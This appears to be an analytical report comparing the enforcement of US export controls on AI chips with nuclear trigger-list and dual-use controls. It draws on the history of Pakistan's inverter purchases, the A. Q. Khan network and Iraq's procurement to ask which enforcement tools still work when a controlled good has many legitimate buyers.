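# Export enforcement for mass-market AI chips and for specialized nuclear equipment

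## Nuclear equipment, AI chips and the tools of export enforcement

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government's permission before sending certain goods abroad. The United States and other supplier countries have long used them to keep equipment for making nuclear explosives away from states that might build a bomb. Since October 2022, the United States has also used them to keep advanced AI chips from China. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual example. Officials enforce both sets of controls with much the same tools, but the goods reach their buyers in very different ways.

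A centrifuge rotor is a thin-walled cylinder that spins in a vacuum to raise the share of uranium-235 in uranium gas. Its wall moves at 300 meters per second or more. The enriched uranium can fuel a reactor or, at higher enrichment, a weapon. The *Illustrative List of Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant Components*, an appendix to the US nuclear export regulations, gives the rotor's diameter (75 to 650 millimeters) and the few materials strong enough for it, including high-strength aluminum and maraging steel. An enrichment plant runs many thousands of centrifuges, but few organizations own such a plant, and hardly anyone else has a use for the rotors. By contrast, thousands of firms buy AI servers, from cloud companies to banks and start-ups.

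### How large the chip market is

In *What you need to know about AI chips*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and two-thirds of the computing power. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei supplied the rest.

These figures are less certain than they look. Most designers do not publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue and prices, and most of the 90 percent confidence intervals in its database, *AI Chip Sales*, span a factor of about two. The Nvidia numbers are the most certain because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed sales through October 2025 of 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch AI's own model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Huang put revenue from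 the Hopper chips at $100 billion, or about $25,000 each. The count excludes gaming cards, which some people also use for AI.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. On its *AI chips* page, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google with its in-house chip, the TPU, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power equals about 2 million H100-equivalents, a unit Epoch AI calculates by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's.

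Although AI chips have thousands of buyers, a handful take most of the supply. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and most TPUs go straight into Google's own data centers. An enforcement agency can monitor five giant American companies, but the other owners are harder to monitor. If chips are divided among owners roughly as computing power is, the remaining 29 percent comes to nearly six million chips.

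### Three classes of goods and the agencies that control them

Rotors are on the trigger list, which covers nuclear materials and equipment whose export "triggers" international safeguards, meaning inspection and accounting, in the receiving country. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses these exports under *Export and Import of Nuclear Equipment and Material*, its main export regulation. Its equipment lists repeatedly use the phrase "especially designed or prepared". A valve or vacuum pump falls under the NRC's enrichment lists if somebody designed or prepared it for an enrichment plant, but the many similar valves and pumps in chemical works are not covered. The Department of Energy regulates know-how. According to its *Nuclear Nexus*, the department controls assistance to foreign atomic energy activities, while the NRC handles equipment and materials.

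Nuclear dual-use items, which have both nuclear and non-nuclear uses, fall to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses dual-use exports and enforces the rules. A finished rotor needs the NRC's approval, but BIS controls the maraging steel that a buyer could make into a rotor. For high-purity graphite and deuterium, the heavy hydrogen in heavy water, jurisdiction depends on the buyer's intended use. The NRC has jurisdiction if the material is for a reactor, and BIS has it if the material is for anything else.

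BIS also controls exports of AI chips, which are legally dual-use items. For goods such as graphite and special steel, the regulator tries to separate harmless uses from dangerous ones, but the feared use of AI chips, training powerful AI models, is also what a great many civilian customers buy them for. The October 2022 rules therefore barred sales of high-end chips to any entity operating in China, regardless of intended use. An enforcement officer checking on a chip mostly needs to know where it is and who controls it, while an officer checking on graphite needs to know what it is being used for.

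Nuclear export controls also have broader international backing than chip controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that export nuclear goods, agrees on its control lists unanimously, and its members write them into national law. The Washington think tank CSIS points out in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* that the chip controls cover items outside any multilateral agreement, and that the United States first imposed them alone. The United States controls chips made abroad through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to foreign goods made with US technology or software. The rule matters a great deal because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips.

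### Licenses, catch-all controls, the Entity List and end-use checks

A license is a government's permission for a specified export. Most controlled goods are on a list, and a seller may need a license to export a listed good, depending on the destination. Under the October 2022 rules, for example, a company needed a license from BIS to sell an H100 to a customer in China. BIS considers the destination, the end user and the end use when deciding whether to grant a license.

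A catch-all control requires a license even for unlisted goods if the exporter knows, or has been told by the government, that they are meant for a forbidden end use or end user. A firm that knows its ordinary industrial pump will go into a nuclear weapons program needs a license to export that pump. Catch-all rules were a response to purchases by the Pakistani and Iraqi nuclear programs, and US end-use rules long applied only to weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022, according to CSIS, BIS extended them to the production of advanced semiconductors in China.

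The Entity List names foreign organizations to which specified exports need a license, and BIS usually refuses to grant one. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and AI chips, is on the list, so a supplier may need a license to sell Huawei a component that it could sell freely to another firm in the same city. BIS can add to the list quickly, and on December 2, 2024 it added 140 companies. Allied governments mostly cannot do the same. According to CSIS, the European Union has no equivalent list and has to rely on sanctions law, while Japan's list covers only organizations involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

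In an end-use check, a government checks the buyer before granting a license (a pre-license check) or the goods after delivery (a post-shipment verification). In a post-shipment verification, for example, an inspector might visit a data center and compare the serial numbers on its servers with those in BIS's records.

Each tool depends on different information. A licensing officer can only judge a sale that somebody has applied for. The Entity List works only when the buyer uses a listed name or one that the seller can connect to it, and an inspector has to know which building to visit. The catch-all rule is the most demanding of the four because it depends on the exporter's state of mind.

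### What an exporter has to know

A company that ships a listed good without the required license can face civil penalties regardless of what it knew. If the good is unlisted, or another firm has resold it, the case usually depends on whether the company had knowledge. Under the US export rules, knowledge includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", and an official may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of facts. The Department of Commerce proposed revising this definition in 2004, but the old wording was still in force two decades later.

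In *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*, Carlson, a consultant, and Huneke, a lawyer, trace the standard to US anti-bribery law. That law has used the same test since 1988, and the export rules adopted it in 1996. Carlson and Huneke cite a bribery case in which the evidence of knowledge was circumstantial. The defendant knew that corruption was pervasive in the country, knew of press reports about his business partner, and had put shell companies between the partner and himself. They expect BIS to build export cases the same way.

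Such a case is built on "red flags", features of a transaction that suggest diversion, which means sending a good to an unauthorized user or place. A typical one is a declared use that does not fit the customer's line of business. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) summarizes BIS's guidance, under which a red flag creates a duty to inquire and an exporter may not "self-blind" by avoiding the relevant information. The sale can go ahead if the inquiry clears up the doubt. Carlson and Huneke list eight public sets of red flags and warnings that US agencies had issued by the end of 2023, and they think a company would struggle to plead ignorance of them. That is probably right as advice to compliance departments but less certain as a prediction about enforcement, since they acknowledge that the standard has no bright line and that companies may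 be able to defeat it in court, at considerable expense.

### From the designer to the user

The knowledge standard matters so much for AI chips because the company that designs a chip often does not sell it to the company that uses it. Avellar and Grunewald describe several sales routes. Some end customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, which mount the chips in finished machines. Still others buy through wholesale distributors. The few large distributors are TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Distributors rarely deal with end customers and instead sell through smaller resellers around the world.

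When Nvidia sells chips directly, it knows who is getting them. More often, it sells to a server builder and may not know who ordered the finished machine. A 2023 estimate that Epoch AI uses in its sales model attributed only about a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue to H100 servers that Nvidia had packaged itself. When sales go through a distributor, at least two companies stand between Nvidia and the user, and often only the reseller has met the buyer, who can also resell.

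The US government also has less information at about the same points. An exporter files the details of a shipment electronically before it leaves the United States, and BIS can read the filing, but the filing doesn't cover a later sale between two companies abroad.

In cloud rental, the chip never moves. A data center in Malaysia, for example, can buy its servers lawfully, keep them all in its racks, and rent their computing power over the internet to a customer in China. The chip designer and the inspector can both account for the hardware without learning who is using it. Epoch AI noted that US rules generally permitted such rentals as of April 2026, subject to end-use restrictions and screening against sanctions lists. That was before the US data center rule of November 2026.

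Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended to divert them. The reseller is liable, even if it is a foreign firm that has never done business in the United States, because US export law applies to the goods wherever they are. BIS can impose civil penalties on such a firm without involving another agency, but a criminal case needs an indictment by the Justice Department and then, if the accused is abroad, an extradition. Tracing the chips is even harder because it requires access to foreign company records and perhaps inspections abroad, which may be impractical unless the other government cooperates.

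Avellar and Grunewald conclude from this that checks on export documents can confirm that US companies and their overseas subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers, but would not cover indirect sales. The nonprofit C4ADS puts more weight on the exporter's duties in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). It reads BIS's regulations as already requiring exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, and notes that recent rules and guidance name red flags specific to resellers and distributors. It still finds gaps in enforcement and asks for stronger verification of intermediaries. The two accounts are compatible. An exporter has to ask who the final buyer is, but if the reseller lies convincingly and nothing else looks wrong, the exporter has probably met its obligation even though the chips are diverted.

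Much of this enforcement would be easier if AI servers were as unusual as centrifuges. According to the NRC's appendix, many of a centrifuge's stationary parts are neither difficult to make nor made of unique materials, but a plant needs so many of them that the quantity ordered can be an important sign of the end use. An order for a thousand AI servers is a much weaker sign, because any growing cloud company places orders of that kind. Regulators also lack the staff and money to examine each AI chip sale the way they can examine the sale of a rotor. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027 to cover every dual-use good the agency controls, while Nvidia's data center business alone took in $131 billion in the nine months to October 2025. The practical question is which parts of export enforcement depend on a good being rare, and which still work when thousands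 of firms have a legitimate reason to buy it.

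## Nuclear trigger-list exports: few buyers, every sale examined

The controls on centrifuge rotors and similar equipment go back to one clause of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Members may not supply a country that has no nuclear weapons with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing plutonium or enriched uranium, unless the material comes under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. The treaty does not define the quoted phrase. According to the United Nations (2000), 15 states that supplied nuclear goods, or might soon do so, met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to agree on a definition. Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, chaired the meetings, and the group is still called the Zangger Committee.

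### The trigger lists

The IAEA published the committee's list in *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (INFCIRC/209, 1974). Ten governments, including the United States, the Soviet Union and West Germany, wrote to the IAEA on the same day to say they would follow two attached memoranda, one on nuclear material and one on equipment. The equipment memorandum covered sales to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT. The seller's government had to specify that the plant's nuclear material would not be diverted to explosives, and satisfy itself that the IAEA would apply safeguards. It also needed assurances that the buyer would not pass the item on to another such state without the same arrangements. According to the Zangger Committee, its members made these commitments as unilateral declarations, not as a treaty, and put them into effect through their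 own export laws.

The 1974 list is short. It names seven reactor items, from complete reactors to coolant pumps, and two materials, heavy water and graphite. Equipment for separating uranium isotopes, which includes centrifuges, takes up a single line.

India's nuclear test in May 1974 showed that a country could use technology supplied for peaceful purposes to build a nuclear explosive. The main suppliers, including some that had not joined the NPT, began meeting in London in 1975. In 1978 this Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) published guidelines with its own trigger list as IAEA document INFCIRC/254. The two lists differ only slightly in scope.

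The trigger list's detail and thresholds have changed a good deal since 1974. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023) name eleven kinds of centrifuge component and five groups of auxiliary equipment. In 1974 a country could buy up to 30 metric tons of nuclear-grade graphite a year before the rules applied. The limit is one kilogram in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), which reproduces a slightly older edition of the NSG guidelines. That edition also lists the supports and baffles inside a reactor vessel, which the 1974 text left out because reactor builders normally supplied them with the reactor and a separate sale seemed unlikely.

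The conditions of sale have also become stricter. In 1992 the NSG's members agreed to require full-scope safeguards, meaning a buyer country without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, not just the material at the plant that receives the goods. The group made an exception for India's safeguarded civilian plants in 2008.

### "Especially designed or prepared"

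The trigger list defines items partly by what they were made for, whereas the United States defines controlled AI chips purely in technical terms. For example, the 2023 guidelines cover centrifuge valves only if they are especially designed or prepared for a gas centrifuge enrichment plant. Without that condition, many ordinary industrial valves would be on the list. The technical description covers bellows-sealed valves, in which a flexible metal sleeve prevents leaks around the stem, with an inside diameter of 10 to 160 millimeters. The valves must be made of, or protected by a layer of, a material that resists uranium hexafluoride, the corrosive uranium gas that flows through the centrifuges. These materials include stainless steel, copper and aluminum, which are common in industrial valves.

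The U.S. Department of Energy's *Especially Designed or Prepared (EDP)*, a short guide to recognizing such equipment, illustrates the condition with two Hoke valves. One is a standard valve with many non-nuclear uses. The other is the same valve modified to fit a cascade, the chain of connected centrifuges through which the gas passes. The modified valve is useful only for that purpose, so it is a trigger-list item.

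The trigger list covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, so preparation alone is enough. A valve from a vendor's catalog can become a trigger-list item if it meets a customer's specification for a particular nuclear application. Special design is not enough if the item has no nuclear function. The Department of Energy gives the example of a trash can built to fit an odd corner of a reactor building, which is not a trigger-list item.

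The definition leaves exporters with some guesswork. The list's entries are examples, and an item that performs a listed function may need a license even if no entry names it. The Department of Energy attributes the gaps to some items being classified and to negotiated lists lagging behind technology. According to the 2016 IAEA text, governments should not let anyone defeat the controls by shipping components separately, but they were still looking for a workable definition of a component.

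AI chips offer no such dividing line, because nobody has to modify an H100 before using it to train a dangerous model.

### One sale, from application to report

Suppose an American manufacturer wants to sell a batch of modified valves to an enrichment plant in the Netherlands, which has no nuclear weapons of its own. The sale needs a specific license, which covers one named transaction. The manufacturer sends a completed NRC Form 7 and a fee to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Office of International Programs.

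The commission must send some applications to the executive branch for review, and the NRC's *Executive Branch review* lists which ones. They include applications for reactors, for more than 10 grams of plutonium, and for the first shipment of equipment to any foreign reactor. Exports that assist isotope separation also need review unless the executive branch has approved that category in advance, so the valves would normally be reviewed. The reviewers must judge whether the sale would be "inimical to the common defense and security", whether it meets the licensing criteria, and how well the buyer's country has kept any cooperation agreement with the United States. The statute in OpenJurist's *Export licensing procedures* gives them 60 days.

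Meanwhile, diplomats collect promises from the buyer's government. *Company Files for Part 110 Export License with NRC*, a US government guide for exporters, describes the process for complete facilities and nuclear material. The State Department coordinates the review with the Energy, Defense and Commerce Departments and obtains assurances that the foreign parties have authority to receive the goods. The NSG guidelines also call for formal assurances for equipment such as the valves. The Dutch government would have to rule out any use in a nuclear explosive and agree to keep safeguards on the equipment even if its agreement with the IAEA ended. Because the valves are enrichment equipment, the Dutch government would also need American consent before transferring them to another country.

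British officials follow the same guidelines. According to the UK's *Export of nuclear equipment material and technology*, some assurances arrive within weeks and only a fraction take more than a year. Governments with large nuclear industries often have officials trained to answer such requests, while others need longer to understand what they are being asked to promise. If the equipment came from a third country, or contains trigger-list items that did, the British government must also get that country's consent.

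The licensing test itself is brief. For separate pieces of equipment, the eCFR's *Export licensing criteria*, part of the online Code of Federal Regulations, list four conditions:

- The IAEA will apply the safeguards that the NPT requires.
- Nobody will use the equipment in a nuclear explosive device, or in research on one.
- The buyer will not transfer it to another country without US consent.
- The export is not inimical to the common defense and security.

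A complete reactor has to meet further conditions, including physical security and a cooperation agreement between the two governments.

Both the commission and the executive branch can stop a sale. Under the eCFR's *Issuance or denial of licenses*, the commission must deny any export application that the executive branch does not recommend for approval. If the executive branch approves but the commission cannot make the findings the law requires, the commission must publish its reasons and send the application to the president. It must also explain the delay to the applicant if it takes more than 60 days after receiving the executive branch's judgment, according to FindLaw's *Commission review*.

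Exporters must also report what they have shipped. The United States has an Additional Protocol with the IAEA, an agreement that gives inspectors more information than ordinary safeguards do, including information about exports. The eCFR's *Reporting requirements* set a deadline each quarter for reporting the previous quarter's shipments of the nuclear equipment that the protocol lists. The reports go to BIS, and the Commerce Department runs the national database that the United States uses to make its declarations, as the NRC explains. The IAEA can then ask the importing country to confirm that it received the goods. Exporters may send their reports by email, by fax or on paper, which would hardly work for tracking millions of AI chips.

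### Sales that need no application

Officials do not examine every trigger-list sale in advance. The NRC's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a leaflet produced with the Department of Energy, explains that exports of lower proliferation significance can go out under a general license. Exporters do not apply for this standing permission, and whether it covers a sale depends on the item, quantity and destination. Parts of the same reactor can need different licenses. According to slides from an NRC meeting, a coolant pump needs a specific license, while pressure tubes and zirconium tubes can qualify for a general one.

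Even when a company ships reactor components under the general license, the government learns who received them. By February 1 each year, the company must report what it sent, roughly when, and to which countries and end users. The government reviews these sales after they happen, but it still reviews every one, provided that the exporter reports honestly.

### Safeguards as a continuing check

The buyer's plant is already under inspection by the time the valves are installed. Safeguards mainly concern nuclear material. The operator records the uranium that enters and leaves, and IAEA inspectors check those records against their own measurements, which should show whether uranium is missing. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits.

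Safeguards inspections are a stronger end-use check than a single post-shipment visit to a data center, because inspectors keep coming back for as long as the plant handles uranium. But they check the equipment only indirectly, since the 1974 memorandum places safeguards on the material that the equipment processes. An inspector can verify the uranium without accounting for every spare valve. If somebody took a few valves to a secret plant but left the declared uranium alone, the material accounts would show nothing unusual.

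AI chips have no counterpart to uranium, because training a model produces no material that an inspector could weigh. A data center also uses electricity in much the same way whether the model is forbidden or permitted.

The nuclear guidelines also cover cases where safeguards fail. If the IAEA can no longer apply them, the supplier and the buyer's government should arrange their own verification, and a buyer that refuses should let the supplier take the equipment back. If the IAEA reports a serious breach, suppliers should consider suspending trigger-list sales to that country while the agency investigates. Recovering a reactor that has been running for years would be very difficult, but a country whose plants depend on foreign fuel or spare parts has reason to take a suspension seriously.

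### Why the procedure is feasible

A procedure that can involve four departments, a regulator and a foreign government would be unworkable for most industrial goods. It works for enrichment valves because there are few enrichment plants, they stay in one place, and the supplier governments know nearly all the legitimate ones. Delays are also tolerable because a nuclear plant takes years to build and runs for decades. If an AI chip had to wait a year for a diplomatic note, it would lose much of its time as a leading product.

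The number of suppliers is also manageable. The NSG has 48 participating governments, according to the group's own account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Members do not vote on each other's licenses, and the guidelines are not legally binding, but every member has committed to applying the same conditions. A buyer that one government turns down cannot easily find another supplier within the group.

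Slow technical change helps too. The Nuclear Suppliers Group generally updates its lists once a year and passes the consolidated changes to the IAEA for official publication every three years. Its last fundamental review ran from 2010 to 2013 and produced 54 amendments. That pace is adequate for goods such as heavy water, whose annual threshold was 200 kilograms of deuterium in both 1974 and 2016. Chip designers, by contrast, bring out a new generation every year or two.

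The United Nations extended case-by-case approval to dual-use goods for one buyer, Iran. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, a state that wanted to sell Iran goods on either of the NSG's lists generally needed the Security Council's permission for each sale, and a Procurement Working Group reviewed the proposals. The Working Group's coordinator briefed the NSG on this "procurement channel" from 2016 to 2025. The channel resembles the US chip controls on China because both apply special scrutiny to one country's purchases of goods with many civilian uses. But the channel had three advantages that the US controls lack: Iran had agreed to the arrangement, the Security Council's rules applied to every supplier, and IAEA inspectors were already working in the country.

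### What the procedure misses

The 2026 IAEA document reports that suppliers have refused items on the control lists to few NPT members, and that nearly all refusals concerned countries with unsafeguarded nuclear programs. Refusals may be rare because the screening deters bad applications or because most buyers are harmless. The low refusal rate is weak evidence about covert programs, because a covert program would not normally apply under its own name.

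A covert program may not need to buy anything on the trigger list. The Department of Energy's guide describes a modified Hoke valve that somebody bought in its standard version and then altered "in house". A covert program can likewise import the ordinary valve and modify it at home, without asking a foreign government for a trigger-list license. The same route exists for other centrifuge parts. Under the eCFR, the Commerce Department controls rotor and bellows equipment as dual-use goods, although finished rotors and bellows are trigger-list items.

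Iraq, an NPT member, exploited this gap by importing dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover and using them to build trigger-list equipment. Suppliers could no longer treat a buyer's membership in the treaty as sufficient reassurance. VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025) recounts that in 1994 they adopted a Non-Proliferation Principle, which requires an exporting government to satisfy itself that a sale would not contribute to nuclear proliferation, even if the buyer meets every other condition. The principle gives a licensing officer grounds to refuse a suspicious sale, but only if the exporter applies for a license.

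## Inverters for Pakistan and machine tools for Iraq: how catch-all rules began

In 1977 Emerson Electric Industrial Controls, a British company in Swindon, shipped inverters for Pakistan's uranium centrifuges without applying for an export license, because British law did not require one. An inverter sets the speed of an electric motor by changing the frequency of its power supply.

A centrifuge needs an inverter because mains electricity alternates too slowly. A simple two-pole motor turns about once per cycle, so on Britain's 50-hertz supply the wall of a rotor 100 millimeters across would move at about 16 meters per second. Reaching 300 meters per second takes nearly 1,000 hertz. Henderson (2004) explains in *Musharraf's Mess* that the textile spinning industry also uses inverters, to get a reliable flow of electricity. India's foreign minister mentioned their use in making synthetic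 fiber when members of his parliament asked about the Emerson order (Rajya Sabha, *Supply of Electrical Control Equipment to Pakistan by a British Firm*, 1978).

### The first order

Pakistan began looking for inverters in 1975. That August a physicist at its embassy in Belgium contacted a Dutch company about them, according to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Pakistan also approached Emerson, and British and Dutch officials knew about it by October but took no further action. *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077* (2023), an online archive's summary of a letter from Britain's Department of Energy, gives the reasons: the model was unclassified, inverters had many non-nuclear uses, and governments did not yet regard Pakistan as a "sensitive" country.

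An order followed in 1976 through a West German firm, TEAM Industries. *The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia* (Craig, 2014), a doctoral thesis based on British and American archives, gives the fullest account of what happened next. British officials learned of the order late in 1976 and suspected a centrifuge plant. They asked the West German government whether its export rules covered the inverters, and waited about nine months for a proper answer. In September 1977 the German licensing office replied that the inverters were probably for enrichment, but that German law did not apply because a British company was making and exporting them. The British government's lawyers thought the responsibility was German, because Emerson was supplying TEAM and TEAM was supplying Pakistan.

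Britain had no clear legal way to stop the sale either. The trigger list covers equipment especially designed or prepared for enrichment, and the Foreign Office concluded that these inverters were not on it. At the end of September, officials from several departments met and decided that they did not have sufficient legal grounds to stop the export, and the first batch went to Rawalpindi. Two weeks later an analyst at the Ministry of Defence advised stopping the export "if at all possible". The ministry could think of no use for the inverters except in a centrifuge plant. It estimated that each one could run 1,000 centrifuges, and that the whole order could run enough centrifuges to make uranium for ten or more weapons a year.

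Officials also considered asking Pakistan for a written assurance about the end use. The obvious objection was that Pakistan would say the inverters were for something harmless, and Britain would then have to accept the answer or accuse a friendly government of lying. Michael Wilmshurst of the Foreign Office still thought Britain should ask, because if Pakistan refused, Britain could report the refusal to the NSG as a sign of an illicit enrichment plant. Nothing came of the idea. A false assurance may be useful later as evidence, but officials who can't inspect the factory can't test the assurance when they receive it.

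### The textile mill

In March 1978 Emerson's managing director, E. S. Harris, told the Department of Energy about a second inquiry, for inverters worth £2 million. The new customer, Weargate, was a British supply agent acting for Pakistan and said the inverters were for a textile mill. Harris, who had also reported his suspicions about the first order, said the specification resembled that of the inverters in Britain's enrichment plant at Capenhurst.

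The claimed use was plausible in general but not for this mill. Kit Burdess, a diplomat at the British embassy in Islamabad, happened to know the factory and reported that it could not spin cloth and made its goods from materials produced elsewhere in Pakistan. This was a successful, if informal, end-use check, but it depended on a diplomat's local knowledge. Burdess nevertheless advised against blocking the sale because he thought that would push Pakistan to buy more secretly.

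Britain asked the United States for its view. The State Department memorandum *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan* (Locke, 1978) records the reply that inverters might fall within the spirit, if not the letter, of the trigger list. Locke added that the department had no information that Pakistan was working on centrifuges. American officials were then focused on a plant France had agreed to build in Pakistan to extract plutonium from spent fuel, and in April they questioned whether the British evidence was good enough. By Craig's account, they did not react to the enrichment program until late summer.

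### Parliament and the control of November 1978

The order became public through Frank Allaun, a Labour member of Parliament who campaigned against nuclear weapons. In July 1978 he asked in writing whether the government had considered TEAM's purchase in the light of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Tony Benn, the energy secretary, answered that equipment "specially designed" for a centrifuge installation had not needed a license at the time of the sale but did now, according to *HC Deb 21 July 1978 vol 954 cc454-5W* (1978) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

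The reply was less reassuring than it sounded, because an inverter suited to both a centrifuge and a spinning machine was not obviously "specially designed" for either. A month later, ministers were still discussing whether to control inverters. Allaun never disclosed who had told him about the order. The files that Craig read show officials worrying about the matter from late 1976, although several histories treat Allaun's question as the moment when the government began to take it seriously. Allaun made the officials' discussions public. By October national newspapers were reporting that the government had pressed Emerson to drop the contract.

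The case against a ban was serious. According to an official letter summarized in *Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023), controlling a product with so many industrial applications would require officials to make a great many decisions and to have information about end use. Several countries made inverters, so a British refusal might only delay Pakistan. *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023) summarizes further objections, which concern Emerson itself. Pakistan already had similar inverters from the first contract, engineers trained to repair them, and full information on their design. An ordinary electronics manufacturer could copy them, and Emerson's personnel manager told the *Guardian* that there was "nothing magic" about the equipment. Canceling the order would also mean unemployment at Emerson.

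Benn and the foreign secretary, David Owen, accepted most of this but decided to control inverters anyway. Benn's officials conceded that the measure would do little unless other suppliers copied it. Craig thinks the modest cost made the decision easier. The same government was pursuing a sale of Jaguar strike aircraft to India, and would not give up a contract of that size for the sake of nonproliferation, even though the United States feared the sale would push Pakistan further toward the bomb.

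The control took effect on November 9, 1978. As the trade minister described it in Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979), it covered any inverter, or "frequency changer", with a multi-phase output of 600 to 2,000 hertz, regardless of what the equipment was designed for. A rotor 100 millimeters across, turning once per cycle, would have a wall speed of about 190 meters per second at the bottom of that range and 630 at the top. Customs officers could now apply the control from a data sheet and no longer had to judge the maker's intention. Because the rule applied to every destination, honest textile companies abroad now needed a British license too. The broad scope was partly deliberate. According to *Pages 59-62 from FCO 372113* (2023), officials wanted to present the measure to Pakistan as a general control and avoid discussing their specific suspicions.

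The government soon had to widen the rule, and in 1979 it added the parts and sub-assemblies of frequency changers (Hansard, *HC Deb 02 July 1979 vol 969 c431W*, 1979). Pakistan responded to the tighter rules of the late 1970s by buying components instead of complete units, according to Fitzpatrick's *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (2007), a speech drawing on the study of nuclear black markets that he edited for the International Institute for Strategic Studies. Peter Griffin, one of Pakistan's regular British suppliers, boasted that his shipments always complied with the controls in force.

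The ban stopped most of the equipment, but Allaun said in July 1979 that a third of the order had reached Pakistan and that the rest was finished but still in the factory. Some of the shipped equipment may have left after he first raised the matter. In Hansard's *HC Deb 09 July 1979 vol 970 c39W* (1979), he asked why the previous government had told him that a consignment leaving Tilbury in August 1978 had no relevance to nuclear weapons. The new minister replied that he could not account for his predecessor's decision.

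### Asking other countries to follow

Britain had begun lobbying other supplier governments in late October 1978. Its officials drew up a list of countries Pakistan might turn to next. They were sure that France, West Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland could make inverters, and thought many others probably could. Most of the governments they approached were sympathetic. The Dutch doubted they could get information about orders, and Sweden seemed reluctant to extend its controls without more specific evidence.

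According to the National Security Archive (2011), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, Britain wanted the NSG to list such dual-use items, but the group did not agree for years. Britain and the United States therefore had to persuade suppliers one sale at a time. By August 1981, the United States had sent about 300 formal protests to governments whose companies were selling to Pakistan. A US arms control official judged the effort relatively successful, especially against enrichment. For example, it had stopped exports of centrifuge rotors from Switzerland and bellows from France, although 1,000 bellows got through first. West Germany had halted its own exports of inverters only after another series of protests.

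That official had helped run the campaign and was writing in the middle of it, so his verdict deserves some caution. The CIA had warned as early as December 1978 that Pakistan might obtain the main components it lacked. Pakistan did get the bomb and tested it in 1998, but delay was the realistic aim from the start. US officials hoped to make Pakistan build for itself what it could not buy, and to exploit its shortage of engineers.

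Nuclear controls also dealt with goods that were not specialized, as the inverter case shows. Inverters had lawful civilian buyers, several countries made them, and middlemen placed both orders. But officials had it easier than they do with AI chips in two respects. The contract they blocked was for 12 large inverters at £1.25 million, according to a press report summarized in *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023). The specification was also unusual enough for the manufacturer to recognize it twice, whereas a company that sells AI servers gets no such hint.

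### Centrifuge parts from Malaysia

Twenty-five years later, Pakistan's supply network was selling centrifuges as well as buying parts for them. It was led by A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who had brought centrifuge designs home from the Netherlands, and Libya was one of its customers. A Malaysian engineering firm made centrifuge components to order and said afterward that it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. According to CFR's *NONPROLIFERATION*, a company in Dubai received the parts from Malaysia and loaded them onto a German ship bound for Libya, and the authorities seized them in October 2003. Finished parts of this kind would have been trigger-list items in a country that belonged to the NSG, but Malaysia was not a member. A workshop with good machine tools can make a specialized part from a drawing without knowing what it is, which is a reason to control the machine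 tools as well. Fitzpatrick pointed out in 2007 that many countries still had no laws on nuclear-related trade, and a catch-all rule cannot work without an export law to attach it to.

### Iraq's purchases

Iraq bought much of what it needed with licenses. Between 1985 and 1990 the US Commerce Department approved 771 licenses for exports to Iraq, worth about $1.5 billion, for goods that included computers and other electronics. Exporters did not use every license, so Iraq received less than that. The figures also cover dual-use goods of all kinds, most of which had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The American failure still differed from the British one. Britain had no power to examine the first sale of inverters, whereas American officials examined the sales to Iraq and approved them. Washington was then trying to improve relations with Iraq, which had been at war with Iran for most of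 the decade.

European companies supplied much of the heavier equipment. Fitzpatrick blames weak controls on dual-use goods, poor enforcement, the greed and naivety of businessmen and scientists, and an elaborate Iraqi system of front companies. Iraq also acquired one of its suppliers, the British machine-tool maker Matrix Churchill, and in 1987 secretly bought half of another, H+H Metalform, a German specialist in flow-forming machines. These machines shape metal into thin-walled tubes such as centrifuge rotors, and are also useful for making rocket casings and ordinary industrial cylinders.

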